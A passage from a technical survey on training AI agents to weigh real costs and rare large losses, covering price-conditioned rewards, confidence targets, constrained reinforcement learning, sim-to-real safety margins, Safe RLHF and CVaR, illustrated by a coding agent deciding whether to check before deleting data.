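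The simulated and real shops differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how training without real losses affects an agent. The real customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed bargaining with the agent and tricking it, whereas the simulated customers in the first Vending-Bench only chose whether to buy. The models and tools also differed. No one trained two copies of a model, one with realistic losses and one without, and had each run the same shop. However, the comparison shows that a high balance in simulation is poor evidence of how an agent will handle a customer who wants a discount.

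### Training an agent to read the price

If models don't respond properly to prices in their instructions, training can teach them to. Price-conditioned training changes the usual loop as follows:

1. Draw a price at random for the episode, for example between $50 and $50,000 for lost data.
2. Write the price into the agent's instructions.
3. Let the agent act, then calculate its reward as the value of the completed task minus the price multiplied by the amount lost or used.
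4. Update the policy and start again with another price.

At deployment, the deployer replaces the random price used in training with the real one. If there is a 1% chance of loss and a check costs $5, the agent should have learned to skip the check when the loss is priced at $50 and make it when the loss is priced at $3,000.

The second step is essential because an agent that cannot see the price can at best act on the average. If the price were either $50 or $3,000 with equal probability, the average would be $1,525. The agent would then check whenever the chance of loss exceeded 0.33%, which is the wrong threshold for both deployers. The same applies to fees, with the number of tool calls or seconds in place of the amount lost.

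In an early attempt to train on stated confidence targets, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drew a target between 0 and 1 for every question, put it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. After training, the model refused about equally often whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to the training algorithm, which cancelled most of the penalty before it reached the policy.

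The algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. It then divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A higher penalty widens the spread by the same factor as the differences, so if a group contains only two distinct rewards, the penalty drops out. In a group of four answers, three right and one wrong, the updates would receive these values:

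| Penalty for an error | Right answer, with division | Wrong answer, with division | Right answer, without division | Wrong answer, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 9 points | +0.58 | −1.73 | +2.5 | −7.5 |

With division, training discourages the wrong answer equally under either penalty. The size of the penalty affects training only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. When they put the division back into their own method, the model again stopped distinguishing between targets, which is good evidence for their explanation.

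Without the division, a few errors at high targets can swamp everything the model learns from errors with smaller penalties, because the penalty t/(1 − t) reaches 99 points at a target of 0.99. He and colleagues therefore shrink all the rewards at high targets. In the strongest version, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The threshold stays the same because multiplying every outcome by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is better. They start training with the full penalties, so that the model learns to distinguish between them, and gradually move to the reduced ones to keep training stable.

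With this method, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained more often as the target rose, from about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9, averaged across eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. In a separate test on competition mathematics, abstention rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of 0.01. When told to answer everything, the model was right about as often as one given ordinary training.

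Even so, an average accuracy of 81% is well short of a 90% target. The shortfall was largest where the model was least able to answer correctly. On obscure factual questions, a larger model trained in the same way was right only 8% of the time when it had to answer. Its score on these questions, averaged over all the targets, was −0.13, which is better than the −0.31 from ordinary training but still worse than not answering at all. The model had learned to respond to the penalty for mistakes, but it still failed to recognise some of its own.

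A different approach trains the model to estimate how likely it is to be right, and a program then applies the price. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for correct answers and for accurate confidence, using the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. In a comparison by He and colleagues, neither this method nor their own came out clearly ahead. With all benchmarks weighted equally, the confidence method scored better with the smaller model and theirs with the larger one. The main advantage of the confidence method is that a deployer can change the price without relying on the model to read it. However, the trained model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, which is far too coarse to apply a threshold of 99.83%.

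Other methods set the reward for abstaining to suit training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a separate amount for abstaining. That amount depends on how hard the question is for the model, and it falls when the model abstains too often and rises when it abstains too rarely. If the amount is 0.3, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 30%. Such adjustments may keep training stable, but they fit the threshold to the training run, and a deployer whose mistakes are expensive would need a different one.

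### Prices that training did not cover

A model trained on a few targets may learn those cases without learning the general rule. Moon used examples, rather than reinforcement learning, to train an open model to answer or abstain at targets of 0.5 and 0.9. At a target of 0.3, which was not in its training, the model should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered 17% at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. A version trained on four targets got the order right, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It also had more training examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

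Training on more targets did not make the model follow them reliably when the wording changed. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words but left the target at 0.75, the version trained on four targets answered 93% of questions. A coding agent that responds correctly to the price of lost data under one set of instructions could ignore it under another, so training should vary the wording as well as the price.

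He and colleagues trained on a much denser range of targets, up to 0.9, where the penalty is 9 points, and the model continued to behave sensibly up to 0.95, where it is 19. The cleanup example needs a penalty of 599, more than 60 times the highest in training, and the trend may not continue that far. Extending the training range to cover it would also be difficult. At a target of 99.83%, the strongest version of the reduced reward gives less than 0.002 points for a right answer and takes away almost a full point for a wrong one, so the easiest thing for the model to learn is to abstain every time. To learn anything better, it would need practice on cases with risks both above and below 1 in 600, and some way to tell them apart.

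Prompts rarely contain a price. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a confidence threshold, and that a penalty reflecting the likely harm would depend on the problem, the application and the people affected. Using a single figure for "a mistake" also gives every mistake the same weight. The owner of a shared disk may know what an hour of downtime costs but not what a colleague's old research data is worth, and the colleague may not know until the data is gone.

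A rough price for a loss is good enough when the risk is clearly high or clearly low, as with the users' folders and scratch folders earlier. It is harder to rely on one for rare losses, where the right decision depends on the price, and some losses people are unwilling to price at all. A hospital may refuse to put a money value on an injury to a patient, yet have a firm view on how many wrong doses a year it will tolerate.

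## Can real costs be imposed as limits during training?

The designer can directly limit an expected cost, such as the hospital's number of wrong doses, and the training algorithm searches for the penalty that keeps the agent within that limit. But the algorithm can measure costs only where the agent trains, so an agent may stay within the limit in a simulator and exceed it in deployment.

### From a limit to a price

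The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Each step produces a cost as well as a reward, and the aim is to find the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J_R(π) is the policy's expected return, J_C(π) is its expected total cost per episode, and d is the limit. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. The cost can be an amount of money, or 1 for every lost directory.

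Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that specifying a reward and constraints can be more convenient than producing the right behaviour through the reward alone. A limit of one loss per 1,000 tasks means the same whether a completed task earns 1 point or 100, but the effect of a 50-point penalty depends on the size of the reward. People may also agree on a tolerable rate of accidents when they can't agree on what an accident costs. If the deployer knows the cost of a loss, a penalty equal to that cost is better, because a limit gives the agent no reason to cause fewer losses than it allows and applies however expensive it is to meet.

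Suppose the coding agent can tell two kinds of cleanup apart. In 20% of tasks, skipping the check carries a 1% risk of destroying valuable data, and in the other 80% the risk is 0.05%. A check costs $5 and always prevents the loss. The deployer allows one loss per 1,000 tasks.

| Policy | Losses per 1,000 tasks | Cost of checks per 1,000 tasks | Losses if real risks are double |
|---|---|---|---|
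| Skip every check | 2.4 | $0 | 4.8 |
| Skip all low-risk checks and 30% of high-risk ones | 1.0 | $700 | 2.0 |
| Skip only low-risk checks | 0.4 | $1,000 | 0.8 |
| Skip nothing | 0 | $5,000 | 0 |

The second policy is the best within the limit. Skipping the low-risk checks saves the most money relative to the risk and causes 0.4 losses. Skipping all the high-risk checks would add 2 more losses, so the agent can skip up to 30% of them without exceeding the limit.

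A common way to find such a policy is to introduce a multiplier, λ, which is the price per unit of cost. The reward and the constraint then form a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, maximising this is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Run the policy on a batch of tasks and adjust it to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
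2. Compare the average cost in the batch with d. Raise λ if the cost was above the limit and lower it if the cost was below, but never let λ fall under zero.

In the example, λ starts at zero and the agent skips every check. That causes 2.4 losses per 1,000 tasks, so λ rises. When λ reaches $500 per loss, skipping a high-risk check has an expected cost of 1% × $500 = $5, the same as making it. Above $500, the agent makes all the high-risk checks, losses fall to 0.4 per 1,000 tasks, and λ falls. λ therefore settles around $500, where the agent's expected cost is the same whichever high-risk checks it skips.

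Training under a cost limit may not settle smoothly. If the policy responds abruptly, it can swing between skipping all the high-risk checks and skipping none, and meet the limit only on average over training. The deployer gets one saved copy of the policy, so engineers need to measure that copy's losses.

The final multiplier also helps check whether the limit is set sensibly. If a deployer's data is worth $3,000 and the multiplier is only $500, the limit is too loose, because making the remaining high-risk checks would cost $300 per 1,000 tasks and prevent 0.6 losses, worth $1,800. A limit below 0.4 losses per 1,000 tasks would be too strict for this deployer, because the agent would have to start making low-risk checks and the multiplier would jump to $10,000, more than the data is worth.

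According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the multiplier method is guaranteed to find the best policy within the limit if it has infinite data. With finite data, the measured cost is noisy. For example, an agent that skips every check would cause no losses in about 9% of batches of 1,000 tasks, and the multiplier would then fall even though the agent was far over the limit.

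The method also lets the agent break the limit until the penalty is high enough. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a factory floor, so Achiam and colleagues designed their 2017 algorithm to keep every intermediate policy within or near the limit. It allows only small changes at each update, so that data from the old policy can predict the cost of the new one, and it picks the best new policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. It guarantees only a loose bound on how far a policy can exceed the limit, because the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that multiplier methods kept to the limits more consistently than this algorithm in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Neither approach guarantees that any single episode will be safe.

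### When the limit holds only in the simulator

If the real risks are double the simulated ones, a policy that exactly met a limit of one loss per 1,000 tasks in training will cause two per 1,000 in deployment. The algorithm worked correctly, and no one could have detected the problem from the training data.

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. With a training limit of 0.5 losses per 1,000 tasks, the agent would skip only 5% of the high-risk checks. Checking would cost $950 instead of $700, but if the real risks were double the simulated ones, the agent would still stay within the deployer's limit of one loss per 1,000 tasks. However, the designer must know roughly how wrong the simulator is, and the algorithm must be able to meet the tighter limit.

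*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested such margins on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target past obstacles. Lowering the limit in simulation reduced the real car's costs. But even with a training limit of zero, the car exceeded its real limit, because the algorithm failed to find a policy that met the stricter one. A uniform margin also makes the same allowance for simulator error everywhere, although the simulator may be accurate on a straight and inaccurate in a fast turn.

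Domain randomisation, which trains the policy across many simulated conditions, doesn't solve the problem by itself either. As and colleagues give an example with two actions, either of which can lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. Suppose the chance of reaching that state is 55% for the first action and 50% for the second in every simulator, and the limit is 55%. Training chooses the first action, which earns more and just meets the limit. If the real chances are 60% and 55%, only the second action is safe, even though every simulator was off by only five percentage points.

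Their own method, SPiDR, adds a margin that depends on where the simulators disagree:

1. Create many simulators with different physical parameters, such as friction or motor strength, drawn from a plausible range.
2. Run the policy in one of them. At every step, have several others predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. Calculate the disagreement, v, by adding up the variances of the predictions for each component of the state, such as position and speed.
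4. Replace the cost c with c + wv, where the weight w controls how cautious the training is.
5. Train with any ordinary constrained method on the new cost, leaving the limit d as it was.

Disagreement among the simulators counts toward the limit, so the policy avoids situations that they can't predict reliably. If this added amount made skipping a high-risk check count as a 2% risk instead of 1%, the coding agent would skip 15% of those checks instead of 30%. It would then stay within the deployer's limit even if the real risk in those tasks were 2%.

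The proof has two parts. As and colleagues first show that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus

γL/(1 − γ) × the average distance between simulated and real next states,

where L is the steepest rate at which the expected future cost can change as the state changes. If training adds the largest possible value of this term to the cost at every step, any policy that meets the limit in simulation also meets it in reality. This requires L and the distance to be finite, and some policy has to be able to satisfy the stricter problem.

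Calculating that distance requires data from the real system, so the second part of the proof uses the disagreement instead. With high probability, the distance is at most a constant times v plus some error terms. Most of these terms shrink as the number of simulators grows, but one doesn't, because it reflects how far the real system lies from the simulators as a group. The proof assumes that this gap is small, that the possible states are bounded, and that the predictions always vary at least a little. The last assumption excludes the most worrying case, where all the simulators make the same wrong prediction.

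These assumptions suit robots better than coding agents. If every sandbox restored deleted files, a deletion would have the same lasting effect in all of them, so v would be zero. One wrong character in a path can also turn a harmless command into a $3,000 loss, which makes L so large that the bound is almost useless.

To test SPiDR on real robots, As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran each one five times on the car or ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Policies trained with domain randomisation stayed within the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both. The legged robot followed commands about as well under either method. The car did better at its task with SPiDR, because the more cautious policy drove slowly enough not to overshoot the target.

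To choose the weight w, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it in tests on the real system until the cost is close to the limit. The first deployment can be safe only if the initial guess is large enough, which simulation alone can't confirm.

### Disturbed actions and imperfect controllers

Another way to prepare an agent for a simulator's inaccuracies is to interfere with its actions during training. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) first train a "guide" whose only task is to explore without exceeding a cost limit. Random noise, or an opponent trying to raise the cost, distorts the guide's actions, much as unfamiliar friction or weight would. The guide then helps train a second agent, the student, in the new environment. The student acts until it first incurs a cost, then the guide takes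 over for the rest of the episode.

They prove that if the guide stays within its limit under every change in the dynamics up to a certain size, it will also stay within that limit in any new environment whose dynamics differ by no more than that amount. The two environments must offer the same actions, and the guide must be able to observe everything relevant to safety. The theorem is almost true by definition. It is harder to determine how large a change a given amount of noise protects against, which theory can establish only in special cases.

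Zubia and colleagues therefore tested the guides in simulation, with 64 combinations of mass and friction. At one noise level, the worst-case cost fell from 805 to about 3 in the simplest of three tasks, but rose from 537 to 859 in the hardest. They trained only one batch of guides, so we can't tell from these figures which noise level is best. In a separate test with a heavy robot on a slippery floor, a student with a robust guide incurred almost no cost from the start of training. Some guides were safe but taught the student poorly. A guide that does nothing, like the coding agent that leaves the disk full, satisfies every limit but teaches the student nothing.

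For one class of machines, engineers can calculate the safety margin explicitly. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study systems in which one part affects another but not the reverse. For example, a drone's tilt determines how it moves, but its position doesn't affect how it tilts. They train the policy on a simplified drone that reaches any commanded tilt instantly. A separate controller tries to follow the policy's commands on the full drone.

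If the policy has at most a probability δ of leaving the safe area in the simplified model, the full drone stays safe with a probability of at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

e₀ is the initial error in the tilt, and D limits how much the commanded tilt changes in total. Errors fade more slowly when α is larger, and each change of command adds more error when β is larger. L, a different constant from the one in SPiDR, measures how strongly a wrong tilt affects the drone's movement. If the last term comes to 2 percentage points and the deployer wants 97.5% safety, the training limit should be 0.5%. The formula covers only errors in following commands. It assumes that the simplified model predicts exactly how the drone moves at a given tilt, so it does not protect against effects the model leaves out, such as wind.

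In a simulated test, the drone left the safe area with slow, poorly damped controllers, but never in 100 attempts with any of the better ones. This only weakly supports the guarantee, because the theorem limits the expected number of unsafe steps in a whole episode, whereas the training run used that number divided by the episode's length. A limit of 2.5% on this average would allow about five unsafe steps in a 200-step episode.

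### Limits for language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced constraints into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. In ordinary RLHF, people give one overall preference, but here they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. They then trained the language model to maximise helpfulness under a limit on the cost, adjusting the multiplier during training.

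After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The constraint doesn't account for all of this improvement, because each round also added new training data, and the later rounds included prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. In a more direct comparison, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the two aims as well as the multiplier did. In theory, a fixed weight close to the multiplier's final value should do about as well, but adjusting the multiplier during training finds that value in one run, without a separate run for every guess.

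Safe RLHF limits the average cost of responses because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the original goal, which was for every response to have a cost of zero or less. Since harmless responses have negative costs, a batch of very harmless answers can offset a harmful one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit, and builds on the method to address this. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to conversations with no fixed length and proves that its algorithms converge.

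*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the multiplier to GRPO, the algorithm whose division by the standard deviation cancelled most of the penalty for wrong answers in the previous section. If training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the result, changing λ also changes the standard deviation, which alters the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. The paper's method avoids this by scaling the reward and each cost separately before combining them. The designer states each limit as a rate, such as stepping on lava in at most 1% of episodes in a small grid world. Separate scaling made training more stable and improved compliance with the limits in the grid world, simulated driving and mathematical reasoning.

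Rare losses remain difficult for this method. If one attempt in 1,000 results in a loss, fewer than 1% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts would contain a loss. The agent would learn nothing from the other groups about which actions cause losses.

Limits on spending are easier to train because every attempt uses a measurable amount of the budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained language model agents to use simulated apps within a budget of steps, tokens or calls to other programs. All the agents saw their total and remaining budget at every turn, but those trained only for task success still often overspent. The table compares four of the rewards that took the budget into account. The shortfall is how far, on average, a method's share of tasks completed within budget fell below the best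 method's.

| Consequence of exceeding the budget | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A learned price plus a charge for the size of the excess | 2.9 |
| No reward | 3.3 |
| A reward of −1 | 6.0 |
| A learned price alone | 7.5 |

Withholding the reward did nearly as well as the best method, and the difference means little because each method apparently had only one training run. A reward of −1 generally produced the best compliance, but probably made the agents too hesitant when they were close to the limit. Lamb and colleagues capped the learned penalties so that, under the learned penalty alone, a success over budget never scored below a failure within it. Unlike a true multiplier, a capped penalty can't keep rising until the agent complies, and no method achieved full compliance at every budget.

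Researchers have also applied constraints to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. *Physical AI* describes SafeVLA, which trains the models that control these robots on a variety of risky scenarios and alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier.

### Rare disasters and missing cost signals

A limit on average cost still permits rare disasters. An average of $3 per task allows a $3,000 loss once every 1,000 tasks, but also a $3 million loss once every million tasks. The losses can also fall unevenly. If a limit of one loss per 1,000 tasks covers two deployers with the same number of tasks, the agent can meet it while causing two losses per 1,000 tasks for one deployer and none for the other. Lamb and colleagues noticed the same problem with budgets, where an agent could overspend on tight ones and make up for it on generous ones, so they learned a separate price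 for each budget.

One option is to count unsafe steps instead of adding up their costs. Rabiei and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every unsafe step. If the expected total cost per episode is at most δ, the probability of any unsafe step in an episode is at most δ, because every episode with an unsafe step has a total cost of at least 1. This limits how often disasters happen, but it treats a scratch and a wreck alike. A designer could set a separate, much stricter limit for wrecks, but checking a limit of one in a million would take millions of episodes. Another option is to limit the average cost over the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk, which the next section explains.

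Some actions can be blocked altogether. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which tests language model agents on clinical decisions, combines Girgis and colleagues' method with a filter that removes inadmissible actions before the agent chooses. A coding agent's sandbox can also block any deletion outside the current project. Such blocks don't depend on averages or on a well-trained policy, but they work only for actions that someone can identify in advance as forbidden. The sandbox rule doesn't cover deletions inside the project, where the same command may be right for one directory and disastrous for another.

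Every constraint also needs a cost signal, and a loss that the signal omits has no more effect on training than one that the reward omits. Designers tend to choose what they can measure. As and colleagues worried about falls and damage to the legged robot, but they limited how often a joint came near the end of its range, because the robot measures joint angles reliably. Learned signals also contain errors. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified the safety of about 15% of responses, and the multiplier can enforce a limit only on the cost that the model outputs.

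Other models or human experts can supply part of the signal. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses a model that understands images to score pictures of the simulation for danger. This made the agents safer, but the scores did not predict violations. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study methods that infer unstated constraints from experts' behaviour. Such methods could infer a rule against emptying certain directories because experienced programmers never do it, but those programmers may only have left them alone because they never needed the space.

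For the coding agent, the training software could compare the disk before and after each task and count against the agent every file that disappeared without an instruction to delete it. This count is easy to produce, but a temporary image adds as much to it as the only copy of somebody's thesis.

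## How can training take account of losses that are rare and large?

Training can fail to account for a rare loss in two ways. The agent may never encounter the loss, and so learn nothing about it. Or it may encounter the loss at a realistic rate, but so many episodes are harmless that taking the risk still gives the highest average return. Changing the episodes on which the agent practises helps with the first problem. The second needs a different objective, because the average return can be high even if an occasional loss ruins a deployer. The limits on average cost in the previous section have the same weakness.

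Suppose one directory in 1,000 holds valuable data and the coding agent can't tell which one. If it cleans up 1,000 directories in training without checking, there is a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance that it destroys no valuable data and so gets no sign that skipping a check can cost anything. In about a quarter of such runs, it would destroy valuable data at least twice, and skipping would seem to cost $6 or more per directory, although the true average is $3. The same training could therefore, by chance, teach one agent to skip the $5 check and another to make it.

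### Making dangerous episodes common

Designers can draw dangerous episodes more often than they occur in deployment and then correct for it. The correction, called importance sampling, multiplies each episode's contribution by a weight:

w = probability of the episode in deployment / probability of the episode in training.

If one sandbox in ten holds valuable data, instead of one in 1,000, an episode with valuable data gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and any other episode gets 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. An agent that skips the check destroys valuable data about 100 times in 1,000 cleanups. Each $3,000 loss counts as $30, so the average cost is still $3, but the typical error of that estimate falls from $3 to 28 cents. Without the weights, skipping the check would seem to cost $300 on average, and the agent would check everything.

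To set the weights, the designer still needs the real probability of a loss, which planting valuable files in sandboxes doesn't reveal.

Testers of self-driving cars have the same shortage of dangerous events. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used recorded traffic to train simulated drivers to make a dangerous manoeuvre at a critical moment. They removed uneventful moments from the training data because these would have obscured the few that mattered. They then tested a real car among these simulated drivers on motorway and city test tracks. The method estimated accident rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic, without biasing the estimates. It tests a finished driving system, but Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing driverless vehicles, quotes Feng as saying that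 it could also speed up training.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, did use dangerous episodes for training. In their driving simulation, the agent follows an erratic driver who makes a random decision every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard in 0.2% of them, so only about 4% of the 30-second episodes include hard braking. Their sampler learns which conditions are dangerous:

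1. Draw 80% of the episodes from an adjustable distribution of conditions and 20% from the original one.
2. Find the episodes with the worst returns and shift the adjustable distribution towards the conditions that occurred in them.
3. Update the policy with importance weights, then repeat.

The sampler began to produce more turns and hard braking. The trained agent kept a larger distance from the car in front, and its average cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than that of agents trained by standard methods. To keep training stable, Greenberg and colleagues also limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5. In the cleanup example, this limit would raise the weight of a loss from 0.01 to 0.2 and make skipping seem to cost $60 on average. A designer who cares about exact prices should therefore oversample less aggressively.

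### What an average hides

An agent that maximises its average return will skip the check even if it knows the exact risk. Compared with checking, skipping gains $5 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $2,995 in the other, for an average gain of $2 per case.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over only the worst fraction of cases, α. If X is the result, then

CVaR_α(X) = the largest value, over all η, of η − E[max(η − X, 0)]/α.

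The best η is the highest result among the worst fraction α of cases, which here is a gain of $5. At α = 1%, a tenth of the worst cases are losses of $2,995 and the rest are gains of $5, so the average is 0.1 × (−$2,995) + 0.9 × $5 = −$295. Checking scores zero because it is the baseline.

| Cases included | Average result of skipping the check |
|---|---|
| All | +$2 |
| Worst 50% | −$1 |
| Worst 10% | −$25 |
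| Worst 1% | −$295 |
| Worst 0.1% | −$2,995 |

In this simple decision, switching to CVaR has the same effect as multiplying the price of lost data by 1/α, as long as the probability of losing the data is below α. At α = 1%, the agent acts as if the data were worth $300,000 and skips the check only if the risk is below 1 in 60,000. A larger penalty would produce the same behaviour. CVaR is more useful when many things can go wrong at different costs, because the designer then chooses one number instead of inflating each price separately.

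An older approach maximises E[X] − k·Var(X), the average result minus a multiple of the variance, which measures how widely results spread. But variance is a poor guide to disasters. Skipping the check has about the same variance as tossing a coin for $95, a bet few deployers would worry about. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) also note in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* that variance penalties underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes. These penalties also count unusually good results against the agent.

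The exponential, or entropic, objective gives large losses much more weight. It maximises

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)],

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. For small β, this is close to the average minus β/2 times the variance. The quantity 1/β is an amount of money and roughly reflects how large a loss the deployer can absorb. If 1/β is $1,000, skipping the check scores about −$14, whereas at $100,000 it scores +$1.95. The break-even point is about $3,160.

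A deployer who cannot absorb a $3,000 loss may reasonably pay an extra $2 per cleanup to avoid it. A large insurer that covers a million cleanups a year would spend $5 million on checks but lose only about $3 million without them. If the losses were independent, the total would rarely differ from $3 million by more than $200,000, so the insurer would do better to skip the checks. But losses caused by AI agents are probably not independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a faulty update could cause thousands of deletions in a week.

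Pricing a loss accurately can sometimes replace risk aversion. If losing the data would close a business worth $50,000, the real cost is at least $50,000, and skipping the check costs $50 on average. An agent that maximises average reward with that cost included would run the check. A risk measure helps mostly when nobody has worked out what such knock-on losses would cost.

### Learning from the worst episodes

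Tamar and colleagues derived a way to train a policy on CVaR directly. It follows the gradient

∇CVaR_α = E[(R − v) ∇log P(episode) | R ≤ v],

where R is the return, v is the return at the edge of the worst fraction, and P is the probability of the episode under the current policy. In practice, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run N episodes and sort them by return.
2. Set v to the return of the best episode among the worst αN.
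3. Make the actions in each of those episodes less probable, in proportion to how far its return falls below v.
4. Discard the other episodes and repeat.

In ordinary training, subtracting any constant baseline from the return gives the right update on average, but here the baseline must be v. An algorithm that ran the ordinary update on only the worst episodes could therefore be badly wrong, however much data it had.

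With α at 1% and 400 episodes per update, the method learns from only the four worst episodes and wastes the rest. If one cleanup in 1,000 destroys valuable data, about two thirds of these batches contain no such loss, and their four worst episodes are only ones where the agent was slow or failed its task. Importance sampling helps by putting more of these rare losses into each batch.

An agent that learns only from bad episodes can also fail to learn what works, which Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. In their maze, a short route to the goal passes a spot where a guard is present 20% of the time and, when present, takes 32 points on average. The short route has the higher average return, but a longer, safe route is better in the worst 5% of cases. An agent trained with the standard CVaR method learned neither route. It sometimes took the long route in up to half the episodes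 of a batch, but those episodes went too well to be among the worst 5%, so the algorithm discarded them. In the worst episodes of most batches, the agent wandered until time ran out. These episodes all had the same return, so R − v was zero for each and the policy did not change.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that when more than a fraction α of episodes share the same lowest return, larger batches make escape within a given number of updates exponentially less likely. Their solution starts with α at 100%, which is ordinary training, and lowers it gradually, while the sampler supplies dangerous conditions. In the maze, without the gradual start the agent didn't learn the long route, and without the sampler it learned the short one.

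Distributional methods instead learn the whole distribution of possible returns. For any action and any fraction τ, a network estimates the return that the agent will fall below with probability τ. The average of these estimates for τ between 0 and α is the CVaR. Every episode helps to train the network, although Greenberg and colleagues found similar limitations in these methods.

A network can also miss losses that are rarer than the lowest fraction it evaluates. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses actions using 64 evenly spaced fractions, the lowest of which is 0.78%. In the cleanup example, even a perfectly accurate network would return a gain of $5 at all 64, because the loss occurs only in the worst 0.1% of cases.

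*Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025), which describes a robot arm that works alongside people, reports choosing a constraint on expected cost because CVaR was harder to implement and tune.

### Protection against a wrong simulator

CVaR also protects against errors in the simulator's probabilities. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, imagine an adversary who can alter the transition probabilities at every step. The adversary multiplies each probability by some factor, and the product of the factors along any possible episode must not exceed a budget, η. They prove that

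CVaR at α = 1/η equals the average result under the worst changes within the budget η.

In the cleanup example, the worst 1% corresponds to a budget of 100. The adversary can raise the probability of a loss from 0.1% to 10%, and the average result of skipping becomes 0.1 × (−$2,995) + 0.9 × $5 = −$295, the same figure as before. If a loss required two unlucky events, the adversary could multiply the probability of each by ten, but could not multiply both by 100.

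This means that a policy's average return in deployment will be at least its CVaR in the simulator, provided that the rewards are right and no episode is more than η times as likely in deployment as in the simulator. A designer who suspects that losses are up to ten times as common in deployment could therefore train on the worst 10% of simulated cases.

The guarantee weakens quickly in long tasks, because small errors multiply. If the simulator underestimates the probability of each step in a 100-step episode by a factor of 1.05, that episode is about 130 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, which exceeds a budget of 100. A budget large enough to cover such errors would make the agent extremely cautious.

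The entropic objective has a similar interpretation, in which the adversary can change the probabilities by any factor but incurs a penalty that grows with the overall change. The worst change gives each result a weight proportional to exp(−λ × return), so bad results count more but good ones still count. Zhang and colleagues use these weights when their agent chooses an action, with a fixed limit on the overall change.

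### Results with robots

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) tested this kind of protection on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2. They trained policies on flat ground in simulation to maximise average return while keeping CVaR above a threshold, using a multiplier like the one in the previous section. Then they sent the robot up a ramp and across turf with soft cones hidden underneath. The table shows how often it succeeded.

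| Surface | Constraint on the worst 5% | Constraint on the worst 25% | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden cones | 85% | 60% | 55% |

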